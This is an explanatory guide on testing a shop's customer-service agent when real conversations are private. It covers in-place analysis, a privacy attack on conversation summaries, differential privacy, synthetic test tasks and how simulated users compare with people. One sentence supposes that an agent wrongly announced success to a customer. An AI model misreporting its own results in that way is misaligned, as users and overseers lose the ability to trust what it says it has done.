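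### Running the evaluation where the data is

Developers who can't export user data can have their questions answered on the servers where it is stored. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups did this with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each group wrote questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations on Anthropic's servers. The researchers received only categories and the share of conversations in each.

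Badly worded questions were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind the answers. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check the results. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than real traffic, and some questions that worked on it produced misleading categories on real traffic. Anthropic's teams revise their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't because every new set of results needed a privacy review.

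Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. Questions for error analysis therefore need to allow an answer such as "nothing notable". Even then, Anthropic advises against using open-ended groups to estimate how common a problem is, and recommends fixed categories instead.

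If an outside company builds the shop's agent, it could give the shop its evaluation harness. Shop employees would turn real failures into tasks, run each new version on them, and send back only the number of passes for each failure mode. Code-based graders suit this arrangement because a check for a refund record doesn't depend on how somebody worded a question. For an LLM judge, the shop's expert would have to label a sample and report the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Error messages must also stay within the shop, since they may contain customer data. If the counts don't explain a failure, an employee can reproduce it with an invented customer.

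Even counts can reveal information about individuals. In an example from the appendix, 70 of 100 conversations have low frustration and 29 have medium. The remaining one must have high frustration, even if the system suppresses that category for being too small. At the shop, a single failed refund for an unusual product could identify a particular customer.

### Can somebody get private details out of the summaries?

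Clio relies on minimum group sizes and on models following instructions to protect privacy, and there is no proven limit on how much can leak. Before releasing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave them to a team at Imperial College London, which spent two weeks trying to identify users. The team identified nobody, but it linked one group to a particular open-source tool. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

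*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) assumes a stronger attacker, who knows a few facts about a person and can add conversations to the data. On a local copy of Clio, the attack recovered the medical history from up to 65% of invented target conversations, with almost no wrong answers. With Claude models, the share was 17%. In a further test, the automatic privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries that revealed a disease. Most of these experiments used collections of 1,000 conversations. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the attack still exposed 2% of the targets.

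Anthropic argues in its appendix that such an attack is possible but far too difficult for what the attacker would gain. The attacker wouldn't know the research question or the sampling period in advance, and the planted conversations would have to end up in the random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could know the question and the period.

The results for small collections matter more to the shop than to Anthropic, because the shop may have only a few thousand conversations a month and anyone can write to its agent. But the attacker also has to see the summaries, so the risk is much lower if only the development team can read them.

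### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one conversation can affect what is published. Let x and x′ be two collections that differ by a single conversation. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set E of possible results:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Pr stands for probability, and e is about 2.718. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose a result has a 1% chance of appearing without Marta Vogel's conversation. If δ is zero, including her conversation can raise that chance to at most about 2.7% when ε is 1, and at most about 55% when ε is 4. The limit holds whatever an attacker already knows.

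Methods usually achieve this by adding random noise. To publish the number of conversations with a payment timeout, the shop could add noise that averages 1/ε in size. With an ε of 1, a true count of 31 might become 30 or 33, which hardly matters. A count of 1 might become 0 or 3, so nobody could be sure whether that one conversation existed.

Protecting text is harder. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system like Clio with a formal privacy guarantee. The system adds noise to the clustering and the group sizes. A model then picks keywords from a fixed list for sampled conversations, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summaries receives only the most frequent keywords, not the conversations.

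This protection removes a lot of detail. Urania covered 72% of the topics in ordinary summaries at its weakest privacy setting and only 8% at its strongest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even at the strongest setting, the ε values of the separate steps add up to about 5, which is a loose limit. The guarantee covers each conversation separately, so a customer who writes ten times has less protection.

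Still, the noise helped against the attack on Clio. Annamalai and colleagues tried the same attack on Urania with an ε of 25, which in theory gives very weak protection. The share of the attacker's confident answers that were correct fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the model.

### Synthetic conversations with a guarantee

The same guarantee can apply to invented conversations, which developers may then read and reuse without weakening it. Wang, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Struct-Bench*, compared two main ways to produce them:

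- Noisy voting: A model writes conversations without seeing any private ones. Each private conversation votes for the invented one most like it, and a program adds noise to the votes. The model then writes variations of the winners, and the process repeats.
- Training with noise: The developers train a model on the private conversations, but limit the effect of each one and add noise to every update. The trained model then writes new conversations.

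The table shows some of their results on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and a chatbot. Recall is roughly the share of real conversations that resemble an invented one.

| Method | Privacy | Correct format | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with instructions only | Uses no private data | 87% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o with noisy voting | ε = 4 | 86% | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 with instructions, trained with noise | ε = 4 | 55% | 0.31 |
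| GPT-2, ordinary training | No guarantee | 53% | 0.66 |

With noisy voting, more of GPT-4o's conversations resembled real ones, but the set as a whole covered less of the variety in real conversations than a set written without any private data. Conversations produced by training with noise covered about half as much of that variety as those produced by ordinary training.

Both models are old, and newer ones would probably keep the format better. Wang and colleagues raised the share of correctly formatted conversations to as much as 94% by changing the voting method and using Llama 3 8B. But ShareGPT's format is simple, with two speakers taking turns. On paper reviews with branching replies, no method got more than 19% right, and agent traces with tool calls are also complicated.

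Differential privacy limits the influence of any single conversation, so with a small ε, a failure that occurred only once can't reliably appear in the synthetic data. This is the main limitation for error analysis, and better models won't remove it. The shop might get realistic refund requests from synthetic data, but probably not the one with the swapped digits.

### Why imitation gives no guarantee

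A much simpler method is to show a model some real conversations and ask for similar ones without personal details. This may produce more useful test inputs, but it doesn't limit what the model can copy. Suppose a customer returned 40 lanterns after cancelling a wedding on a small island. The lanterns and the island might appear together in one batch of synthetic data out of five if the model saw that conversation, but almost never if it didn't. Small values of ε and δ don't allow such a difference. Telling the model to leave out personal details may make copying less likely, but nobody can prove by how much.

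Liu and colleagues point out that such protection depends on the model and may work less well with a later version. In tests by Annamalai and colleagues, Claude Haiku 3 had instructions to leave personally identifiable information out of its summaries, but 22% of them included the person's age and 49% the disease. The instructions gave names and addresses as examples, not ages or diseases, which may be why the model included these. If the shop uses imitation, someone with access should compare the results with the originals before the developers see them.

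Imitation, noisy voting and training with noise all start from real conversations, so somebody must be able to run a program on them. Tammisto and colleagues searched 75 publications for ways to make realistic test data without such access. Most methods needed real data first. Nine came close to working without it, but none met all the researchers' requirements. A team without access has to start from the product's rules, public data and what its staff know about customers.

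## How are synthetic test inputs made?

A team without usable conversations can ask a language model to invent test inputs. An obvious prompt, such as "Write 50 test messages for a refund agent," will probably produce mostly messages from polite customers who give a correct order number and ask for one simple refund. A finished agent should pass nearly all of these tests.

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, call such requests a common mistake because the results are generic and repetitive. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (2025) describes a similar problem in testing systems that answer questions from documents. Models write fluent, realistic questions, but most are of a few obvious types.

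In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) measured the repetition for an airline agent. They asked GPT-6 Luna for 100 sequences of tool calls and got 56 different ones. Their method, TASTE, produced 68 different sequences of the same lengths. They didn't check how plausible either set was.

Using several models may not add much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models often give overlapping answers to the same open question. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes how far this goes, but in its own test of 15 models, 80.5% of the 750 metaphors for time compared it to a river. The answers also contained 36 other comparisons, and changing the prompt reliably increased the variety.

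### The dimension method

Husain and Shankar suggest deciding in advance how the inputs should differ. A dimension is one way in which they can vary, such as the customer's mood, and has a short list of values. The method has six steps:

1. Choose dimensions that are likely to expose failures. A team with no suspicions should first use the agent a lot or ask friends to try it.
2. Write about 20 combinations by hand, each with one value from every dimension.
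3. Have a model propose more combinations.
4. Have the model turn each combination into a message in a separate call. If it writes combinations and messages together, the wording becomes repetitive.
5. Discard messages that sound unnatural, don't match their combination or closely resemble others.
6. Run the remaining messages through the whole agent and read the traces.

skills.sh's *Generate Synthetic Data*, a set of instructions that Husain wrote for programming agents, recommends starting with three dimensions. It also suggests that somebody who knows the users review the first 20 combinations, since a model can't tell which ones really occur. A model can help with the filtering by rating each message's realism from 1 to 5, and the team can drop those below 3.

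Husain and Shankar don't report an experiment comparing this method with simply asking a model for test inputs. However, *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) chose a similar technique after testing several. The technique gives the model randomly chosen attributes for each test question, has it write five candidates, and keeps the one whose wording differs most from earlier questions.

The shop might choose these dimensions:

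| Dimension | Values | Suspected failure |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Faulty item, unwanted item, wrong item, missing item, question about a refund | Agent treats every message as a refund request |
| Mood | Calm, worried, angry | Agent gives in to angry customers |
| Order state | In transit, partly delivered, delivered, already refunded | Agent pays twice, or refunds something still on its way |
| Eligibility | 30-day limit not passed, limit passed | Agent counts from the wrong date |

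This gives 5 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 120 combinations. Before generating any messages, the team should fix problems it can already see. For example, the shop's policy covers only delivered items, so it needs a rule for items that haven't arrived yet. Suppose the shop decides the agent must not refund items in transit but should give the expected delivery date.

### All combinations or a selection?

The team can list all 120 combinations and remove the impossible ones, or ask a model to suggest realistic ones. The model's suggestions are more realistic, but they would probably leave out rare cases that the full list includes. Husain and Shankar recommend the full list if most combinations are possible, and the model's suggestions if most are not.

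Synthetic inputs need checking whether they come from listing all combinations of attributes or from asking a model for realistic cases. In a HackerNoon article about letters to health insurers, the list of all combinations included a two-year-old with metastatic lung cancer and depression. When the author asked a model for realistic patients instead, one of the first three was an 18-year-old with metastatic lung cancer.

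For the shop, code can remove the impossible combinations. An order in transit can't have passed the 30-day limit, which rules out 15 combinations. A customer whose order is in transit can't report a faulty or wrong item, which rules out another six. That leaves 99 combinations.

If 99 tasks are too many, the shop can use pairwise coverage, where every pair of values appears in at least one test. The original 120 combinations require at least 20 tests, because there are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of issue and order state and each test contains only one of them. The mathematician Colbourn gives the general rule that the minimum is at least the product of the two largest numbers of values. Here, 20 tests are also enough, and 18 are enough without the impossible cases. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists tools for finding such small sets,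 including PICT and ACTS.

Pairwise testing works well for ordinary software because most failures depend on only one or two conditions, as NIST found across a range of applications. But NIST warns that testing pairs is not enough. In the shop's refund policy, for example, the right answer depends on the issue, the order state and the deadline together. In a set of 20 tests, each pair of issue and order state appears once, so the set might include a late request about a faulty delivered item but not a timely one. The shop would do better with 33 tests, one for each possible combination of these three dimensions, with the moods spread evenly among them.

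A test set that covers more combinations doesn't necessarily find more faults. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, therefore also measures how many failures a set reveals.

### From a combination to a message

Suppose the combination is a missing item, an angry customer, a partly delivered order and a limit that has not passed. The model receives these values, a short description of the shop and one handwritten example. It might return this message:

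"I paid for two lamps and there is ONE in the box. This is the second time. Refund the other one today."

A reviewer should check that the customer sounds angry and that the message doesn't reveal what the agent should find by looking up the order. If the customer wrote "my order was only partly delivered", the agent could pass without the lookup. Real customers often don't know that their second lamp is in another parcel, so many wouldn't write that.

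### What an agent test needs besides a message

The lamp message only becomes a task when it has matching records, working tools and an expected outcome.

| Part | For the lamp message | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent database | Order 5120: two lamps at €48 each. One arrived on 10 March, the other is due on 17 March. The test clock stands at 12 March | If the records show both lamps as delivered, the task tests a different situation |
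| Tool responses | `get_order` returns a delivery status for each lamp | The agent can't see that one lamp is still on its way |
| Solvable goal | The customer can give an e-mail address and postcode, and will wait if told the date | The agent can't identify the customer, or the conversation never ends |
| Correct expected outcome | No refund and no changed records. The agent gives 17 March as the delivery date | The grader may reward a refund that the policy forbids |

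*A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) includes an example program that writes test queries for an estate agents' assistant. The program writes a query meant to find several homes only if the test database contains at least two that match. Husain also advises using models to write the user's input but not the expected answer, since the answer would inherit the model's mistakes.

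Someone still has to define the expected outcome of each agent task. A person can do this for 33 tasks by applying the policy to each one. Recent systems try to automate this step for larger sets.

### Building tasks from a policy, a tool list or an old task

*EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from the software company SAP that generates test inputs from an agent's policy. A model extracts rules from the policy and keeps the five most important, which can form up to 32 combinations. For each feasible combination, EdgeGen searches the database for suitable records, then writes a request and the behaviour it expects from the agent. In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange a water bottle for a hoodie. The policy allows exchanges only within the same type of product, so the agent has to check the customer's identity and then refuse.

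EdgeGen can miss policy rules or extract them incorrectly. Compared with a list made by people, it found 92.1% of the rules, and 94.6% of those it extracted were correct. One incorrect rule forbade passengers from exceeding their free baggage allowance, although the policy let them buy extra bags for $50 each. A task based on this rule would penalise an agent for following the policy, even if every record in the task were real.

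*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) generates training tasks, but these have the same parts as test tasks. A model quotes the relevant rules, invents a new customer to whom they apply, and writes the tool calls that a correct agent would make. The system runs these calls on a fresh copy of the database, and the same model then checks the finished task against the full policy in a separate step. The expected outcome therefore comes from the quoted rules, not from a model's attempt at the task.

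Test inputs can be generated from a list of the agent's tools. TASTE picks a varied set of plausible tool sequences, then has a model write a story and records to fit each one. People who start with a customer's story instead tend to use the same few combinations of tools. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) maps which tools each agent may use and which agents may pass work to others. Its generated tests used 54 of 75 permitted links between agents and tools, and 36 of 48 links between agents. At the shop, such a map would quickly show if no test led to `hand_over`.

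Other systems start from the data or the environment. *EntWorld* (2026) uses the structure of a company's database to write tasks and the queries that check them. It runs each query to make sure it works, then undoes any changes. *EnvScaler* (2026) tells its task writer to write tasks that fit the environment's current state, so it shouldn't ask an agent to delete a file that doesn't exist. It then turns each item on a checklist of expected results into code.

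A model can also create a new task by varying one that already works, as with the sibling tasks for the refund timeout. SENTINEL can reduce a difficult task to the step where the agent fails. In one banking task, a customer asked to unlock a debit card, but the agent had to refuse, close the card and order a replacement. The agent wrongly said that express delivery and a premium design were free. In the easier version, the customer asks only for a replacement card.

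### How many generated tasks are faulty?

Two other projects report how many of their tasks passed checking. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tests how agents handle unreliable tools, and *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) tests customer-service agents with emotional customers.

| Tasks | Faults found |
|---|---|
| One prompt with the policy, tools and sample records, tested by Abichandani and colleagues | 30% rejected for an airline, 60% for a shop, 50% for a device assistant |
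| Two older generation methods, tested by Abichandani and colleagues | 20% to 90% rejected |
| EdgeGen | 0% rejected |
| SENTINEL | 17 of 114 attempts (15%) produced no accepted task |
| *Beyond Function Calling* | 108 of 1,250 candidates (9%) failed an automatic test of the expected solution |
| *τ-Emotion-Bench* | 101 of 580 tasks (17%) needed correction after a review by hand |

These percentages aren't directly comparable because the projects checked for different faults at different stages. EdgeGen's 0% is especially easy to misread because the system discards any task that fails its checks and starts again before delivering anything.

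Some faults still get past the checks. Abichandani and colleagues examined 15 failed airline runs and found that four failed because of an invalid task and one because of invalid data. For the device assistant, invalid tasks caused two of 12 failures. The successful runs were even less reliable, as only six of ten airline runs and four of ten device runs should have passed. The others passed because the criteria were too loose, the task lacked details, or the LLM judge made a mistake. The samples are small and count runs, not tasks, but they show that a task can pass checks on its records and feasibility and still have a bad grader.

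Some faults are easy to spot, such as a retail task from an older method whose expected tool call had a street address where the order number should be. Handwritten tasks have faults too. Keren and colleagues used a corrected edition of τ²-bench to classify eight of 50 original airline tasks and nine of 86 retail tasks as invalid.

To check whether a generated task is solvable, TASTE gives an agent the correct tool calls in random order, with some details hidden, and accepts the task if the agent completes it. On the original retail tasks, 97% of the accepted tasks were valid, but most of the tasks were valid to begin with. The figures imply that TASTE accepted about two of the nine invalid tasks. At the same error rates, if half of a generated batch were invalid, only about 79% of the accepted tasks would be valid.

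The check also rejected 17% of the valid retail tasks and 25% of the valid airline tasks. A filter like this could remove tasks that are hard for current models. The reviewers for *OdysseyBench* (2025), a set of office tasks, therefore included good tasks that the model couldn't solve.

For *Beyond Function Calling*, five people spent 800 hours reviewing 1,250 candidates, or about 38 minutes per candidate. At that rate, reviewing the shop's 33 tasks would take 21 hours, though they are simpler and should go faster.

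### Deliberately hard inputs

Test sets often contain too few requests that the agent should refuse or question. Abichandani and colleagues compared ten handwritten airline tasks with ten from EdgeGen. Four of the EdgeGen tasks required the agent to deny compensation, and three required it to check a customer's false claim. None of the handwritten tasks required either.

The shop could write hard inputs such as these:

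| Difficulty | Customer's message | What the agent finds | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | "The pan is scratched. I want a refund." | The order contains two different pans | Ask which pan |
| Conflicting requests | "Refund the kettle and send me a new one for free." | One kettle, paid for once | Explain that the customer can have only one of these, and ask which |
| False claim | "Your colleague already approved my refund." | No approval, and delivery was 41 days ago | Refuse, give the reason and offer a handover |
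| Tool failure | "My toaster doesn't heat up." | `get_order` fails once, then works | Look up the order again and continue |
| Forbidden request | "Send the refund to my brother's card." | The customer paid with another card | Refuse, and offer a refund to the original card |

Every hard input needs a fair solution. The customer with the scratched pan must know which pan it is, and the shop needs a rule that a customer can't have both a refund and a free replacement. For the toaster task, the developer should run the reference solution once with working tools and again with the fault. *Beyond Function Calling* does this for every task, so that a failure caused by a broken task isn't blamed on the agent's error handling.

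A model can also make existing tasks harder. TASTE makes customers vaguer and less cooperative, and adds misleading records, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats. When Gemini 3 wrote these changes, success rates fell by 36% to 55%. SENTINEL adds customers who insist or change their minds, amounts just past a limit, and accounts that look alike. But a task written to be hard may be easy. Wang and colleagues used 22 harder banking tasks in training, and the agent succeeded on all of its first eight attempts at seven of them.

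### Earlier generated tests

Systematic test generation is older than LLM agents. In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, which lists the abilities a language model should have, such as understanding negation, and combines them with different types of test. It fills sentence templates with different words to produce many examples. In 2022, Perez and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic, had language models write the test questions and produced 154 sets about the behaviour of other models. Both projects tested answers to single inputs, so they didn't need to invent a database or tool responses to match each input.

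### What synthetic inputs can't show

Synthetic inputs can show that a failure exists, but not how often users encounter it. Suppose the agent fails every task with a partly delivered order and passes the rest. Ten of the shop's 33 tasks have such an order, so the agent's pass rate is about 70%. The fault might affect only 2% of real conversations if the shop rarely splits orders, or 20% if it often does. The shop can estimate this share without reading any conversations by counting split orders in its database, but the estimate is rough because customers waiting for a second parcel are probably more likely to write.

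The same agent might pass all 33 tasks and still fail with real customers, who may do things the tasks don't cover, such as sending six short messages in a row or calling a saucepan by its brand name. The instructions on skills.sh advise against synthetic data for complex specialist documents such as legal filings and medical records, for languages and dialects that models write poorly, and whenever nobody on the team can judge whether an example is realistic. Husain and Shankar recommend comparing synthetic examples with real ones as soon as real data arrives.

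## How closely do simulated users resemble real ones?

A generated message only starts a conversation. When the shop agent asks for a postcode, or asks which pan is scratched, someone has to answer. A fixed script can't do this reliably because its writer doesn't know what the agent will ask or in what order. Paying people to answer in every batch run would be slow and expensive, so most automated tests use a simulated user.

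### What the simulated customer knows

The simulated user follows instructions that the agent never sees. For the customer with the scratched pan, they might look like this:

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get a refund for the larger of the two pans in the order |
| Facts to give only when asked | E-mail address, postcode, which pan it is, yes to a refund on the original card |
| Facts the customer doesn't have | The delivery date and the refund policy |
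| Persona | Slightly impatient, writes short messages |
| Stopping rule | End the conversation once the agent has confirmed the refund, refused it or handed over |

The model receives these instructions and the conversation so far, and writes the customer's next message. In one τ-bench task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, prefers whichever saves more money if only one is possible, and is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The simulated user can't see the agent's tool calls, and it ends the conversation by writing a special marker. Yao and colleagues let the model's wording vary at random, so each trial of a task produces a somewhat different conversation.

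τ-bench's success check covers only the final database and the required facts in the agent's messages, not the customer's behaviour. If the simulated customer gives up too early, the agent will probably fail through no fault of its own. If the customer names the larger pan in the first message, the agent can pass without asking which one it is, although the task was meant to test exactly that.

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured how often simulated users break their instructions. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the user in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family. In 24.4% of the successful runs, the user violated at least one instruction. The most common violation was revealing information too early. For example, one simulated customer opened with a name and phone number that the agent had not yet asked for.

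Early disclosure lowered the agent's pass rate by only 4 percentage points on average, but it changed the work the agent had to do. In successful runs, the agent made about one fewer tool call. If a new version of the shop agent stopped asking which pan the customer meant, a simulator that volunteered this detail could completely hide the mistake. The pass rate dropped by 52 points when the simulated user abandoned its goal, but this happened much less often than early disclosure.

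The same agent's scores also varied considerably with the choice of simulator, averaging from 64.4% to 79.6% across the four areas tested and from 58.8% to 88.6% on retail tasks alone. Each simulator played each task only once, but the retail difference is much too large to be chance. Jain and Sandhu used one language model both to write the criteria for the users and to apply them, and a separate check by code found some missed actions that the model had overlooked. Their study also measures only whether simulated users follow instructions, and a simulator could do that perfectly and still behave unlike a person.

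### Measuring the difference with a calibration error

To compare simulated users with people, researchers give both the same tasks and the same agent. The average success rates can be misleading, because errors on hard and easy tasks may cancel out. A calibration error prevents this by comparing the rates separately for each level of difficulty:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with humans at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. Suppose 100 people test the shop agent:

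| Difficulty | Human conversations | Success with people | Success with simulated users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40 | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Moderate | 40 | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| Easy | 20 | 85% | 95% | 10 points |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 16 points, but the average success rate is 51% in both columns, so a developer who compared only the averages would see no error.

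### Participants in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play τ-bench customers, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they first ran the retail set five times with GPT-4o playing both agent and customer. They then picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five, giving 18 tasks. Each participant attempted four of them.

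A separate test without people changed only the model that played the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the full set of 115 retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Both figures are averages of three runs that varied by a few points, so the exact size of the 9-point gap is uncertain.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with US participants. Its average with simulated customers was 50% because of how the 18 tasks were chosen. The two averages differ by only about 5 points, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

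The first of these differences may partly come from how the tasks were sorted. A task that the agent passes 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵), so some of the "0%" tasks were probably easier than that score suggests. The same effect can't easily explain the second difference. The average over all retail tasks was about 68%, so tasks that scored 60% should, if anything, do slightly better when repeated.

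The simulated customers also represented some groups better than others:

| US participants | Success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The difference in success remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, but one of the two groups compared had only 22 members. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the calibration error was 18.9 points in India, as high as for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A shop that tested only with simulated customers would not learn that its agent serves some customers worse than others.

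Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones to see who was at fault. The agent was at fault in 49% of the simulated conversations and the customer in 40%. In the human conversations, the agent was at fault in 24% and the customer in 62%. Some of the human customers' errors reflect real misunderstandings that an agent should be able to handle. But the participants were working from a written task, and people can misread someone else's shopping problem in ways they wouldn't misread their own.

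### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people in the US play the customers in all 165 retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, with three people per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then had 31 language models play the customers in the same tasks.

Their likeness score runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six parts. Four compare how people and simulators behave, one is based on the calibration error, and one compares how they rate the agent afterwards. Groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

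The table gives examples of the four differences in behaviour.

| Behaviour | Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Messages of at most three words | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Style | Messages with polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information | Names of orders, e-mail addresses and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o), 3.0% (UserLM-8B) |
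| Reaction to errors | Messages that change strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed only a name and postcode. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote a full sentence, explained that it had forgotten the order number, and later thanked the agent for its help. The simulated conversation took three turns and the human one took eight. In another task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The participant bluntly repeated that it was the wrong one, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

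These measures rely on word lists and simple patterns. The measure of reactions to errors counts changes of strategy whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

Stronger models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, but the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 69.5. General ability and likeness to real customers tended to rise together only in OpenAI's GPT series. One plausible reason is that developers train these models to be helpful and clear, which real customers often aren't.

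A simulator can also produce realistic results without behaving realistically. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 8.1 points, the same as the error between groups of people, but a likeness score of only 60.3.

### Do simulated users make an agent look better?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better, as it succeeded with 63.6% of people and with up to 77.8% of simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues instead found that simulated users made their agent look better on some tasks and worse on others, depending on the difficulty of the task.

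| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | 18 retail tasks, spread evenly over six levels of difficulty | 165 retail and airline tasks |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated users | 50% | Up to 77.8% |
| Calibration error | 15.1 points (US) | 8.1 to 33.9 points, depending on the simulator |

The choice of tasks probably accounts for some of the disagreement. In the smaller study, the agent had never solved a sixth of the tasks with a simulated user, so any error in the simulated result on those tasks had to be an underestimate. The larger study used every task and sorted them by the average result over all simulators, which reduces the effect of an unlucky streak with one model. The agents and participants also differed between the studies. The studies also disagree about message length. Zhou,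 Sun and colleagues describe simulated users as too wordy, whereas in the other study simulated users wrote messages about as long as people's.

Neither study shows how a simulator would perform for the shop. The participants were paid to play a role, so none of them was waiting for their own money. Both studies used τ-bench, which has some tasks with known faults, and both agents are now old. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also kept only conversations where a language model judged that the participant had played the role properly, which may have removed some of the confusion that real customers cause.

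The success check is also open to question. In the larger study, participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench had marked as failed. Some of these agents may have found a good solution that the expected database didn't allow for. In other cases, the participant may have believed an agent that wrongly announced success.

### Training a simulator on human conversations

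If ordinary models are too helpful to play customers, one remedy is to train a model on what people actually write. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) at Meta trained a small model on human conversations, then on people's explanations of why they had sent each message. Finally, they rewarded it for 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as changing the requirements partway through or refusing to answer a question.

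In Phan and colleagues' comparison on τ-bench, the agent's success rate was 63.6% with people and 82.4% to 84.4% with users played by three leading models. With every specially trained simulator, the success rate was within 10.3 points of the human one. However, Phan and colleagues name GPT-5.5 as the agent, and their human figure is identical to the one Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues took the figure from that study, part of the gap comes from the newer agent rather than the simulators.

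Other tests of trained simulators are less encouraging. The four that Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested had likeness scores between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with them than with human users, which the researchers attribute to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions. A success rate close to the human one can therefore also be misleading, because a simulator that makes the agent's job too easy may offset that error by sometimes losing track of the user's goal.

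*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with an agent on things such as web apps and games. The larger MIMESIS model came last overall, with 51 points out of 100. The simulator that came first, with 70, was the researchers' own. Still, these sessions are very different from customer service, so the result suggests that a simulator trained for one kind of conversation may not suit another.

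### Giving the simulator a profile from real logs

A cheaper approach is to leave the model unchanged and give it a description of how a real customer behaves. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) presents CUE, a system that turns a recorded conversation into a list of instructions about behaviour and style, and adds example messages from similar conversations. The paper tests CUE against 483 human conversations on τ-bench, in which GPT-5.2 had succeeded 61% of the time. RealUserSim, an earlier system, also extracts profiles from real conversations. The table shows how far the success rate with simulated users was from the rate with real ones.

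| Model that plays the customer | No profile | CUE | RealUserSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 35 points | 43 points |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 points | 9 points | 11 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 12 points | 32 points |

CUE helped with one model, made no difference with another and made things worse with the third. With GPT 5.4 Mini, it made the messages much harder to tell from human ones but didn't bring the success rate any closer to the human rate. Kantharuban and Mueller conclude that a more human-like persona doesn't necessarily make a simulator better for testing. This approach also needs real conversations, which the shop may not be allowed to use.

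Handwritten instructions can also make simulated users less realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real users. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for real users, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues tried politeness instructions, which improved calibration for some groups and worsened it for others.

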